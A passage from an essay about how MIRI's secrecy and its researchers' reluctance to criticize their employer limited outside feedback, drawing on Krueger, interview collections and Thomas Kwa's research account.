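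One of the article's examples resembles MIRI's situation. The AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. The first was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Soares had said something similar in 2018, when he doubted that many outsiders would benefit from MIRI's rough notes. But most of the groups in the article do publish online, while MIRI withheld its work because it feared the consequences of publishing. If the article's diagnosis is right, MIRI is an extreme case, with that fear as an additional cause.

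Interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) show that people in the field share some of this concern. The mistakes they named included "not enough independent thought" and support for leading AI companies. The interviewer approached several people at MIRI, but none was available, and he warned that the sample was not necessarily representative. The interviews are evidence of a general worry but provide little evidence about MIRI in particular.

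A researcher who had been on MIRI's payroll gave a more direct example. She criticized MIRI for engaging too little with some outside research, then said she had not felt comfortable saying so earlier. MIRI had never pressured her to keep quiet, but she found it unnerving to criticize the people who paid her. In a field with few employers and funders, many people are probably in the same position.

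*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* contains the clearest case of criticism that arrived too late. Kwa said that his team had recently talked to Buck Shlegeris, who pointed out so many problems with its research that Kwa would have left sooner had he known about them. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to lead to many easy discoveries. For its work on symbolic reasoning, the team read a few papers and wrote a modern SAT solver from scratch, but Kwa thought it could have looked at other areas, such as logic. He had the impression that most older attempts at symbolic AI had failed, but did not know why.

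Kwa's project began after MIRI had scaled back the private program, so it cannot explain why the program failed. It also supports a narrower remedy than the one in Transformer's article. The critic who helped Kwa's team was a former MIRI researcher who already understood what the team was trying to do, and a conversation was enough for him to help. MIRI could have arranged similar conversations for the private program without publishing anything.
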